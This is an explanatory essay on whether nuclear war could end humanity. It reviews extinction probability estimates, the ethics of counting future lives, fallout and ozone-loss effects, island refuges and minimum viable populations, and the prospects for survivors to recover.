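In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from nuclear war in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000. As *The precipice* explains, that term covers not only extinction but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. Both AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* present the figure as the chance that nuclear war ends humanity. The figure is Ord's considered personal judgement, not the output of a model. AlterNet adds that he thinks the deaths of billions are far more likely than either extinction or permanent collapse.

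In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median guess was a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people, 10% that they would kill at least a billion and 1% that they would kill everyone. Only a handful of attendees had particular knowledge of nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

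The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much more careful exercise, ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). They exchanged arguments and then estimated the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100. The organisers counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The median estimate was 0.55% among the specialists and 0.074% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought nuclear war was a small part of the total extinction risk, which the specialists put at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%.

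The essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts the chance of extinction far lower, at about 6 in a trillion per year. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in such risks. The estimates cover different events and different periods. To give yearly figures, the last column below spreads each risk evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Average per year |
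|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Nuclear wars kill everyone | 2008–2100 | 1% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Tournament specialists | Nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2022–2100 | 0.55% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Ord | Extinction, permanent collapse or dystopia through nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Nuclear war leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2022–2100 | 0.074% | 1 in 105,000 |
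| *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* | Nuclear war kills everyone | Near future | – | 1 in 170 billion |

Each of these figures combines the chance of a war with the chance that the war kills everybody. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the second. The Oxford respondents' medians imply that about one in ten nuclear wars that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and their medians imply that about one in 54 of those would end in extinction. Oman, a climate scientist who had helped to simulate the cold, gave a much lower chance of extinction, 1 in 10,000 or less, for a 150 Tg war, which would be among the worst of such wars.

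Oman's odds are also hard to reconcile with Ord's. If a 150 Tg war had a 10% chance of happening this century, Oman's figures would put the risk of extinction at 1 in 100,000 at most, a hundredth of Ord's total. Permanent collapse, dystopia or a new arms race would have to account for the rest.

None of these numbers has much data behind it. Only two nuclear weapons have ever struck cities, and no war has killed even a tenth of humanity. Success at forecasting the next year or two is weak evidence of skill at judging events in 2100, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. The lowest figure also leaves out the chance that the essay's method is wrong. If there is a one in a million chance that it is wrong and that the true risk is the superforecasters' 1 in 105,000 a year, that possibility alone contributes about 10 in a trillion, more than the essay's entire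 estimate.

### Why small odds might still matter

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much more reason to fear the famine than extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that opens Shulman's interview with Oman, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the greater one. They are right if only the living count, because out of 8 billion people the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the surviving 1% could carry on a history that may have hardly begun.

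Sagan put a number on this. He assumed a steady population of about 5 billion, lives of 100 years and 10 million years for the species to last, which he took as typical of a successful one:

5 × 10^9 × 10^7 ÷ 100 = 5 × 10^14, or 500 trillion people.

That is a million times the death toll of a war that killed 500 million people. Multiplying 500 trillion lives by even Oman's lowest estimate of the chance of extinction, 1 in 100,000, gives an expected loss of 5 billion, about as many people as would go without food in Xia's worst case. This calculation counts people who might never exist as fully as people alive today, and it assumes that humanity would otherwise last for millions of years.

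Schell recognised that it is hard to say who is harmed if future people are never born. To separate the loss of the species from the killing, he imagined a substance that made everyone infertile but did no other harm. He called the resulting end of humanity "the second death". He argued that it would destroy the "common world" of language, knowledge and institutions that each generation inherits and passes on, an idea he borrowed from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. People now alive take part in that world, so its end would be a loss to them too, however many descendants they might have had.

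He then called the stake infinite and argued that, since any fraction of infinity is still infinite, governments must treat possible extinction as if it were certain. But the same argument applies to almost any policy, including nuclear disarmament, because each has some remote chance of leading to extinction. If every such chance were infinitely bad, nobody could rank one policy above another.

Sagan's finite total avoids that problem, but the expected loss depends heavily on the disputed odds. The loss is almost 5 billion future lives for each year the risk continues at the superforecasters' average rate, and about 3,000 at 6 in a trillion.

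## Fallout, ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Radioactive fallout and the ultraviolet light that would pass through a damaged ozone layer might also kill people who survived the blast, cold and hunger of a nuclear war. In 1982 Martin called fallout the best known of a nuclear war's worldwide effects, and many people at the time expected it to kill people all over the world.

### Local and global fallout

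A nuclear explosion leaves behind radioactive fragments of the uranium or plutonium atoms it splits. Larger weapons get a substantial part of their energy from fusion instead, according to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, so two wars with the same total yield can produce different amounts of fallout.

The height of the explosion matters even more. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and the fragments stick to it. Most of this heavy dust, called local fallout, lands within about a day in a long strip downwind, while it is still intensely radioactive. An explosion high in the air lifts little or no soil, and its fragments form much finer dust that drifts for weeks or years. By the time this global fallout lands, most of its radioactivity has decayed.

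An attacker would use ground bursts mainly against missile silos and bunkers. Air bursts spread blast and heat over a wider area, so they are better at destroying cities and starting fires. The attack that produces the most soot is therefore different from the one that produces the most local fallout.

### How fast the danger fades

The dose rate from fresh fallout falls roughly tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold:

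dose rate after t hours = dose rate after 1 hour × t^(−1.2)

It drops to about a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

Radiation doses are in grays (Gy), a measure of the energy that each kilogram of the body absorbs. About 3.5 Gy over a short time kills half of the people who receive it if they get no treatment. Suppose the fallout in some town gives off 1 Gy per hour one hour after the explosion. Two weeks, or 336 hours, later the rate is

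1 × 336^(−1.2) ≈ 0.0009 Gy per hour.

Adding up the dose over those two weeks gives

5 × (1 − 336^(−0.2)) ≈ 3.4 Gy.

Someone who stayed outdoors would have about an even chance of dying. In a basement that blocked nine-tenths of the radiation, the same person would receive 0.34 Gy, too little to make most people ill. More than two-thirds of the dose comes in the first day, so shelter helps most at the start. Someone who then lived outdoors on the same spot for years could receive another 1.6 Gy, but a dose spread over that time does less harm, and people could move away.

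The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates the local fallout from a hundred 15-kiloton ground bursts. Over the first 48 hours, people outdoors would receive at least 5 Gy as far as 26 kilometres downwind of each explosion, in a strip about 1.3 kilometres wide. The hundred strips would cover 0.6% of the region and contain about 170,000 people at the region's average population density. A strip that crossed a city would contain far more people than average. Strategic warheads are many times more powerful, and unsheltered people in neighbouring countries a few hundred kilometres from an attack could receive lethal doses, according to *Global scale deposition of radioactivity from a large scale exchange*.

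### Doses far from the targets

The best-known estimates of global fallout come from the 1980s, and the National Academies committee of 2025 did not revise them because fallout was outside its remit. SCOPE-ENUWAR's *Report of Workshop on Radiological Effects of Nuclear War* (1988) summarises the work of an international group of scientists who calculated global fallout from wars of 5,000 and 5,300 megatons. The table combines these results with those of *Global scale deposition*, and the last column compares each dose with 3.5 Gy.

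| Place | Dose outdoors over about 50 years | Share of a lethal dose |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spots in the north | 0.4–1.1 Gy | 11–31% |
| 30 to 50 degrees north | 0.2–0.5 Gy | 6–14% |
| Northern Hemisphere average | 0.15–0.20 Gy | 4–6% |
| Southern Hemisphere average | about 0.005 Gy | 0.1% |

The southern average is about 1/700 of the lethal dose, and people would receive it over decades rather than days. By the usual rule of thumb, the northern dose of 0.2 Gy would raise each person's risk of dying of cancer by about one percentage point. That could mean tens of millions of deaths over the survivors' lifetimes, but it would not stop a population from replacing itself.

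In a partial test of the calculations, one model of the 5,300-megaton war reproduced the doses measured in England and Japan after the weapons tests of 1951–62 to within a few percent. But the figures in the table leave out radioactivity that people would eat, drink or breathe in. Even if including it multiplied the southern dose by ten, the total would be only 0.05 Gy. Attacks on nuclear power stations would add more slowly decaying material, mostly in the north.

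Arsenals have also shrunk. American and Russian strategic weapons had a combined yield of about 1,500 megatons by 2020, less than a third of the yield in those scenarios. Smaller warheads send less debris into the stratosphere, so more of it would come down within weeks in the hemisphere where the war took place.

Soot could undo part of that advantage by carrying radioactive particles upwards. According to the University of Exeter, about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material attached to soot from a war on Ukraine's border would come down in the Southern Hemisphere. The share sounds alarming, but the amount is tiny. After ten years the most contaminated parts of the northern mid-latitudes would have about 10 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, or ten radioactive decays a second. With the supplement's own conversion factor, the dose over 50 years is

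0.01 kilobecquerels/m² × 13 millisieverts per kilobecquerel/m² = 0.13 millisieverts.

Natural radiation delivers that much in about three weeks.

### The cobalt bomb

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) did much to spread the idea that fallout could kill everyone. Its characters wait in Melbourne for radioactive air from a war that has already killed the people of the Northern Hemisphere. The countries in the novel use cobalt bombs, which the physicist Leo Szilard had described in 1950 as a warning of what might become possible.

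A cobalt bomb would surround a nuclear weapon with ordinary cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Its radiation would be weaker at first than that of ordinary fallout from an explosion of the same size, but would last much longer, because cobalt-60 takes 5.3 years to lose half its strength. After two weeks, ordinary fallout is down to a thousandth of its level one hour after the explosion, while more than 99% of the cobalt-60 remains. About a quarter remains after ten years, so people could not wait it out in a basement.

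No government is known to have deployed such a weapon. It would do little to help win a war, since the contamination could drift back over the country that used it. Wind and rain would also spread the cobalt unevenly, so even a state that wanted to poison the whole planet might miss some areas. The danger depends on whether someone would build enough of these weapons, which can't be estimated from the doses existing arsenals would produce.

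### How soot and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. In the stratosphere, sunlight splits ordinary oxygen, O₂, into single atoms, which join other O₂ molecules to make ozone, O₃. An ozone molecule that meets a single atom turns back into ordinary oxygen:

O + O₃ → 2 O₂

This reaction runs faster in warmer air, so soot that heats the stratosphere by tens of degrees reduces the amount of ozone. Nitric oxide from a fireball speeds up the same change in two steps:

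NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide comes out unchanged and can start again, so one molecule can destroy many molecules of ozone.

According to Atomic Archive, a National Academy of Sciences study in the 1970s estimated that a war of 10,000 megatons might destroy 30 to 70% of the ozone in the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40% in the Southern. But a warhead needs a yield of about 800 kilotons for its fireball to carry ozone-destroying nitric oxide directly into the stratosphere, and hardly any warheads are now that powerful. Modern forecasts of severe ozone loss therefore depend on soot, and on the same disputed assumptions about how much of it would rise.

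### Ultraviolet light after a small war and a large one

In 2021 Bardeen, Kinnison and colleagues, in *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, calculated the effects of 5 and 150 Tg of soot. Earlier models had included heating by the soot but not its blocking of sunlight, which slows the chemical reactions that need light.

After the 5 Tg war, the world's ozone falls by about 25% within two to three years. The loss is around 10% near the equator and up to 60% nearer the poles, and recovery takes 12 years. The smoke is too thin to block the extra ultraviolet light that the thinner ozone lets through, so UV-B, the shorter-wave ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn, increases from the start, by up to 10% on average worldwide.

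The 150 Tg war destroys about 75% of the world's ozone, and 65% of the ozone in the tropics. Soot shades the stratosphere so heavily that sunlight makes little new ozone. The soot also shields the ground, so surface UV-B at first falls by about 90%. For the first four years, people would get less of the UV-B their skin needs to make vitamin D, and children could develop rickets. The soot then clears faster than the ozone recovers, so after about seven years UV-B is up to 20% above normal, and it stays high for another eight. UV at the wavelengths most damaging to DNA increases by as much as 140%.

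Bardeen and colleagues also calculated the UV Index, the scale used in weather forecasts, on which 11 or more counts as extreme. After the large war it exceeds 35 in the tropics for four years, compared with the 26 that the model reaches in a normal year. The highest value anywhere is 33 after the small war and 50 after the large one. At 50, sunlight would burn skin about twice as fast as the strongest sunlight does now, but that peak occurs near Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

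### Burning plastic and tropical smoke

Modern cities contain chlorine in PVC pipes, cables and window frames, and bromine in flame retardants. Both elements destroy ozone. Yook and Solomon (2025), in *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, added 3 Tg of chlorine, 0.08 Tg of bromine and organic smoke to a 5 Tg war. Hydrogen chloride dissolves in organic smoke particles, where it turns into forms of chlorine that attack ozone. In their simulation, global ozone loss rose to about 40% in the first year. The Future of Life Institute, in a summary of the project, raises the possibility that a war could make the Antarctic ozone hole global.

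That result may be too high. Yook and Solomon based their emissions on 250 Tg of burned fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, this would supply the full 5 Tg only if rain removed none of the soot as it rose. Hydrogen chloride dissolves easily in water, so a rising plume that formed clouds could lose much of its chlorine.

Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, used a newer version of the model and found a much smaller ozone loss, about 12%, from 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan. A simulated war between the United States and Russia did comparable damage with 16 Tg. Zhuo told Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, that rising air in the tropics carries smoke higher and spreads it more widely. The result does not mean that a small tropical war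 would do as much damage as the standard large war scenario, which has more than nine times as much soot as the US-Russia war in this study.

| Simulation | Soot | Greatest global ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | about 12% |
| Bardeen and colleagues, India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | about 25% |
| Yook and Solomon, India–Pakistan | 5 Tg, plus chlorine and bromine | about 40% |
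| Zhuo and colleagues, US–Russia | 16 Tg | similar to their 5 Tg war |
| Bardeen and colleagues, US–Russia | 150 Tg | about 75% |

Estimates for the same 5 Tg of soot differ by a factor of more than three, even though all three teams used related models.

### Skin, crops and plankton

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* turns two of these simulations into sunburn and skin cancer. The time it takes skin to burn is the dose that causes reddening divided by the strength of the UV-B. For fair skin that tans moderately, the dose is about 400 joules per square metre. Average UV-B rises from around 0.48 to 0.68 watts per square metre after the small war:

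400 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 830 seconds, or 14 minutes

400 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 590 seconds, or 10 minutes.

The change in sunburn time is more reliable than the estimated times, because the same method gives a time of less than ten minutes for the palest skin in ordinary sunlight.

With a world population like that of 2000, the 5 Tg war causes 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the first 10 to 15 years and 21,200 to 75,000 over a century. The higher numbers come from Yook and Solomon's chemistry. Skin cancer already killed about 72,000 people in 2000, and the famine estimate for a war of this size is 255 million people without food. The 150 Tg war prevents about 15,800 skin cancer deaths over the century, because the years of darkness reduce exposure to ultraviolet light more than the years of strong sun increase it.

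These estimates have large errors. The paper gives UV-B increases of about 20% and 40% for Bardeen's two wars, twice the figures Bardeen's own team published. With Yook and Solomon's chemistry, it finds an increase of up to 55%, but the peak UV-B is about the same as in Bardeen's small war. The percentage is higher mainly because the newer simulation has less UV-B in normal times. Even if the estimated death toll were a hundred times too low, the corrected toll would still be far below the toll from hunger.

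Ultraviolet light could kill more people by damaging food. In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues 2025), a Pennsylvania State University study of maize, this damage peaks six to eight years after the war. The cold does its worst damage earlier, so adding the 7% loss from ultraviolet light to the loss from cold would overstate the loss in the worst year. The ultraviolet damage would slow the recovery. Farmers who could get the seed to switch to faster-ripening maize as temperatures changed could grow about 10% more over the recovery period.

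Maize may not be typical. In a field experiment cited in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health*, extra UV-B early in the season cut wheat yields by 12 to 20%. Plants also use visible light and longer-wave ultraviolet to repair UV-B damage, and after a small war they would get less of both just as UV-B increased. Bardeen's team calculated that the light that stops plankton from absorbing carbon would increase by up to 11% after the small war, but nobody has worked out how that would affect fish.

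### Whether either could reach everyone

Fallout from existing weapons could kill huge numbers of people near and downwind of ground bursts, but the dose in the Southern Hemisphere would be hundreds of times too small to do that. Ozone loss would increase ultraviolet light in every country, but the extra light would rarely kill quickly, and the skin cancer it caused would mostly kill older people who had already had children.

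The two dangers also require different protection. Gamma rays from fallout pass through clothes and thin walls, so people need to shelter behind thick earth or concrete, mainly for the first days or weeks. A roof or a closely woven shirt blocks UV-B, so a farmer in a hat and long sleeves could work outside even when it was strongest, but might have to keep covering up for ten years. Wild plants and animals would have no such protection. Bardeen and colleagues suggest that people stay indoors, go out at night or cover up, provided that they know about the danger. Survivors without instruments or radio might learn of it slowly, because nobody can feel UV-B until the burn appears.

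The remaining route to extinction, which biologists proposed in 1983, is that separate harms could make one another worse. Starving people could probably be killed by less than the usual lethal dose of 3.5 Gy, but even a tenth of that would be 70 times the average dose in the Southern Hemisphere.

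## Whether survivors could last and rebuild

Cold and fallout would do less harm in much of the Southern Hemisphere than in the north. A nuclear war would end the species only if the people there died out too, either in the first years of famine or slowly over many generations.

### Islands that could feed themselves

In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for places where an industrial society might keep going through a nuclear winter. They took the food that each of 38 island countries normally produces and subtracted the crop losses that Xia's team had modelled. With 150 Tg of soot, five countries still produced at least 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. Three more reached that level with 5 Tg.

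They then compared these eight islands on 13 indicators, such as energy supply, manufacturing, education, health security and political stability, and averaged each island's ranks. The figures below come from the first version of the study. The published version changed some numbers but kept the main conclusions.

| Island country | Normal kcal per person per day | With 150 Tg of soot | Change | Average rank |
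|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | −27% | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | −58% | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | −70% | 2.8 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | −4% | – |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | −13% | – |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | −17% | 4.7 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | −60% | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | −60% | 5.8 |

New Zealand and the Philippines would lose about the same share of their food, but New Zealand could still feed its people because it normally produces nearly four times as much per person, most of it for export. Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another 4 million. Including their present populations, Australia and New Zealand could support about 120 million people, or 1.5% of humanity.

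The ranking gives a rough idea of which islands might keep their industry, but it is a poor guide to where people would survive because it gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as the food supply. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry to lose, and their people could probably go on living much as they do now.

### Why the sea and the south soften the cold

The sea cools slowly because waves and currents mix its surface water with the water beneath, so any loss of heat spreads through a deep layer. Suppose the surface loses 50 watts per square metre more than it receives for 30 days:

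50 W/m² × 30 × 86,400 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 joules per square metre.

Losing that much heat cools the top 50 metres of the sea by about 0.6°C. On land, only the top metre or two would supply the heat, because heat moves slowly through soil. The ground would cool by tens of degrees if it didn't radiate less heat as it got colder. Sea winds carry some of the water's warmth to islands.

Water covers about four-fifths of the Southern Hemisphere but only three-fifths of the Northern. The south also has no nuclear-armed states, so most of the soot would start in the north and thin out before it crossed the equator. Most drinking-water pipes at risk from deeper frost are north of 25 degrees north, according to *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe.

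In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez writes that a war between the United States and Russia would cool the north by 10 to 30°C, and the south and the regions near the equator by 5 to 10°C. Even 5°C of cooling would ruin many harvests. An island's advantage would be greatest in the first years, because the sea would eventually grow colder too.

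### Fuel, medicines and spare parts

Boyd and Wilson doubt that New Zealand could stay industrial without trade, however much food it grew. It imports all its refined fuel, and its only refinery has closed. Lorries carry nearly all its food, and only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric. A single power cable links the two main islands, according to the New Zealand public health group PHCC.

New Zealand had a mild test of this in early 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Tankers normally carry crude oil through the strait to the Asian refineries that supply the country, and some petrol stations began to run out of fuel within days. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, estimate that without any imports, the fuel already in the country would last about 160 days, and only if the government reserved it for essential services.

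Growing food would use surprisingly little of that fuel. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), which Boyd and Wilson helped to write, reports that farmers could grow enough wheat to feed the whole country with 5.4 million litres of diesel a year. Dairy farming would take 38.7 million. If wheat yields fell by 58%, like New Zealand's food production as a whole, the wheat would need

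5.4 million ÷ 0.42 ≈ 13 million litres,

or about two and a half litres per person. In a normal climate, farmers could produce the fuel for the wheat from canola on 1 to 7% of the land where they now grow grain. But New Zealand has very little capacity to turn canola into diesel, and somebody would have to build more before the war.

Medicines would be harder to replace. In *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe*, Wilson, Wood and Boyd (2025) examined ten widely prescribed drugs, including the antibiotic amoxicillin and the asthma drug salbutamol. They concluded that without trade, New Zealand probably couldn't make any of them by modern methods, mainly because it doesn't refine oil. It might be able to make aspirin from willow and insulin from the glands of slaughtered animals. Australia is better placed because it refines oil and has some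 drug factories, but it imports 90% of its medicines.

Machines would also wear out. In a statement from the University of Otago (2023), Wilson said New Zealand couldn't make many of the replacement parts for its farm and food-processing machinery. Boyd and Wilson think the decline might end in something like an 18th-century farming society.

More people would die of infections, asthma and heart disease in such a society, but this is a weak reason to expect extinction. Half of the ten drugs have existed only since about 1971, and 18th-century farming supported more than half a billion people. Losing trade mainly threatens industry and the many people whose food depends on it.

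### How few people would be enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest group that is likely to last. It has to be large enough to survive bad luck, since a single epidemic, a failed harvest or a generation with hardly any girls can wipe out thirty people but not thirty thousand. It also has to be large enough to limit inbreeding, because related parents are more likely to pass on the same harmful gene, and a child who inherits two copies may fall ill.

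In the standard model, a population with N breeding adults loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. With 50 breeding adults, the loss is 1% per generation, so after ten generations, or about 250 years, the population keeps

(1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 90%

of its variation. With 500, it keeps 99%. A traditional rule in conservation biology asks for 50 breeding adults to avoid the worst of inbreeding and 500 to preserve the ability to adapt. The whole group would have to be several times larger, since it would include children, old people and adults who never have children.

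Estimates of the smallest human population that could last vary. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview with her, gives a figure as low as 300. Oman assumed 1,000 to 5,000 when he estimated the chance of extinction. Surveys of wild animals often give several thousand, because they allow for bad years as well as inbreeding.

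A group smaller than the minimum could still survive. Rodriguez points out that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of some inherited diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, but their numbers grew quickly. The example is good evidence about the genetic risks of a small population, but their ancestors lived in towns among many other people, so it is weak evidence that 350 people could survive alone.

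In the famine studies' worst case, about a billion people would still have food, 200,000 times the highest of the human estimates. If 99.99% of humanity died, the 800,000 survivors would still be 160 times that estimate.

But a total of 800,000 would not help if everyone lived in bands too small to last. If they formed 80,000 bands of ten and spread evenly over the world's land, each would have

149 million km² ÷ 80,000 ≈ 1,900 km²,

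a square about 43 kilometres across. Rodriguez expects many of them to meet within a generation, because survivors would gather near water, follow roads and search the same cities for supplies. Seas and mountains would separate some bands, and others might avoid strangers for fear of disease. She spent only about an hour on this question, so her answer is a sensible guess rather than a finding.

### What Toba can tell us

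Oman based his estimate of the odds of extinction on the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Humans survived that eruption without farms or granaries. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that the volcanic winter had reduced the species to a few thousand breeding adults, which would help explain why people today are genetically so similar.

Later work has weakened that idea. Archaeologists found similar stone tools above and below Toba's ash in southern India, and signs that people kept living on the South African coast through the eruption. Mud from Lake Malawi shows no clear sign of severe cooling in East Africa. Geneticists can also explain much of the low genetic diversity outside Africa without the eruption, because only small groups left the continent. Jehn and colleagues say India and sub-Saharan Africa fared reasonably well after Toba.

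If the Toba eruption caused no population crash, people may have survived because the places where they lived barely cooled. In that case, they didn't face anything like the effects of 150 Tg of soot. Volcanic haze also clears sooner than soot. Toba is therefore fair evidence that some regions can stay habitable after a huge shock to the climate, but weak evidence that humans could endure ten years of severe cold.

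The people of that time are also an imperfect comparison. They were far fewer than we are, but every group already knew how to live off the land.

### Ten refuges and one shared disaster

Suppose ten groups survive in different parts of the world, and each has an even chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.5^10 = 1/1,024,

or about one in a thousand. Rodriguez makes the same kind of calculation for 800,000 survivors in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^80, or 45%. At 90%, which she considers the highest plausible figure, it is only about 1 in 5,000. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure.

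It depends even more on whether the groups really are independent. Return to the ten groups, and suppose there is a one in ten chance of some disaster that affects them all and raises each group's chance of failing to 90%. Otherwise each has a 45.6% chance of failing, so the average is still 50%. The chance that all ten fail becomes

0.1 × 0.9^10 + 0.9 × 0.456^10 ≈ 3.5%,

about 36 times higher than before. Almost all of this comes from the shared disaster.

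Cold is the most obvious shared cause because it would reach every group, though far from equally. A new epidemic would have to spread among people who had largely stopped travelling. A renewed war could kill survivors in many places only if somebody still had working weapons and could deliver them. Rodriguez thinks each of these is unlikely to reach everyone. She worries more about all the habitable land being in one region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought or attack might kill everyone left.

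Four of Boyd and Wilson's five islands are in the same part of the Pacific. Australia, the strongest of them, is an American ally with intelligence stations that an enemy might attack, and it could also attract refugees or invaders. Boyd has suggested preparing at least two islands, in different hemispheres. Large South American food producers, such as Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, would also make survivors less dependent on one region. Jehn and colleagues rank Argentina and Brazil close behind Australia, though they warn about inequality and past political instability in the two South American countries.

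### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would kill the survivors within about a generation. She considered three catastrophes:

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
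| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without a change in the climate.

The best reason to doubt her is that most people no longer know how to feed themselves. Well-equipped explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition ate nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly.

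Rodriguez answers that one to two billion people live by small-scale farming and would not have to learn from scratch. Others could learn from them or from books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it, or a close substitute. Reading about a skill is much easier than using it while hungry, but survivors would also have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and fishing rods.

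They would also have some time to learn. She estimates that even if the war destroyed more than half of the food and other goods, what remained could support 800 million people for one to ten years, depending on how much people fought over supplies and how quickly the food spoiled. A nuclear winter could last for most of that time, and farmers' skills would be less useful where their usual crops no longer grew. Her argument is therefore strongest for the tropics and the milder parts of the south.

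Rodriguez cites an estimate that wild food could support about 10 million hunters and gatherers with the simplest tools, fewer than Sagan's 50 million. Skilled subsistence farmers who eat little meat could number up to 3 billion. The 10 million and 3 billion figures are for a normal climate, but even a small fraction of 10 million people would be far more than the minimum the species needs to survive.

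### Slower routes

Her estimates leave out the possibility that survivors live through the winter but then decline over centuries, or remain too few and too poor to survive a later disaster.

Damage to nature could cause a slow decline among survivors. Most simulations of nuclear winter end after 15 to 20 years, and *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system* lists the climate after that and the effects on ecosystems among the least studied parts of the subject. It cites one study that predicts a mass extinction of species. Once survivors had used up their stored food, they would depend on whatever fish, soil and pollinators were left.

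A small population would also take a long time to grow. Growing at 1% a year, 800,000 people would need about 930 years to reach 8 billion again. At 0.1% a year, which is still faster than the average for most of history, they would need about 9,200 years. Boyd and Wilson estimate that eruptions large enough to threaten the world's food happen once every 680 to 2,100 years. The survivors' descendants could expect about one such eruption during the faster recovery and 4 to 14 during the slower one.

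Past eruptions of this kind did not come close to ending the species, even when the population was much smaller than today. Other kinds of natural disaster killed just under 0.2% of humanity in 1931, the deadliest year of the past century. Disasters after a nuclear war are therefore more likely to delay recovery than to kill everyone left, unless the survivors all live in one place.

### Whether industry would return

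Rebuilding would be harder in one respect, because earlier generations have already taken the richest ores and the oil and coal that were easiest to reach. A society without powerful machines might be unable to drill for the remaining oil. Survivors with crude oil would also need a way to refine it. New Zealand, for example, produces crude oil but can't refine it.

Metals would be less of a problem, since most of what people have mined is still in buildings, vehicles and machines. Wilson, Wood and Boyd suggest taking platinum from car exhausts and nickel from stainless steel. Wood, water power and plant oils could replace some fossil fuels, though probably not at first on the scale of a modern economy.

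Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would take it up again if they lost it. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, so nobody can tell how likely a second one would be. But survivors would have a great advantage over the people of 1700, because they would know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible and would have books that explained them.

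How well survivors cooperated could matter as much as what supplies they had. Jehn and colleagues cite research on a cold period that began around the year 536, which found that societies with broad political participation and shared authority tended to cope better. This is only a correlation, and those societies were very different from ours, but it fits Boyd and Wilson's concern that a lack of planning could destroy a country that still had plenty of food.

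Boyd and Wilson conclude that the direct effects of a nuclear winter are unlikely to cause extinction, but that humanity might permanently lose much of its potential. They dispute Ord's expectation that New Zealand would keep most of its technology and institutions. If they are right, humans might survive in the best refuge but still lose industrial civilisation.

A world of ten million farmers that never rebuilt its industry would have suffered a permanent collapse, but its people could still raise and teach children and perhaps live well. Their descendants could try to rebuild at any time over thousands of years, so failure in the first few centuries would not prove recovery impossible. Until they succeeded, they could not deflect an asteroid or ship grain across an ocean after a bad harvest, and the longer this lasted, the more such disasters they would have to survive.
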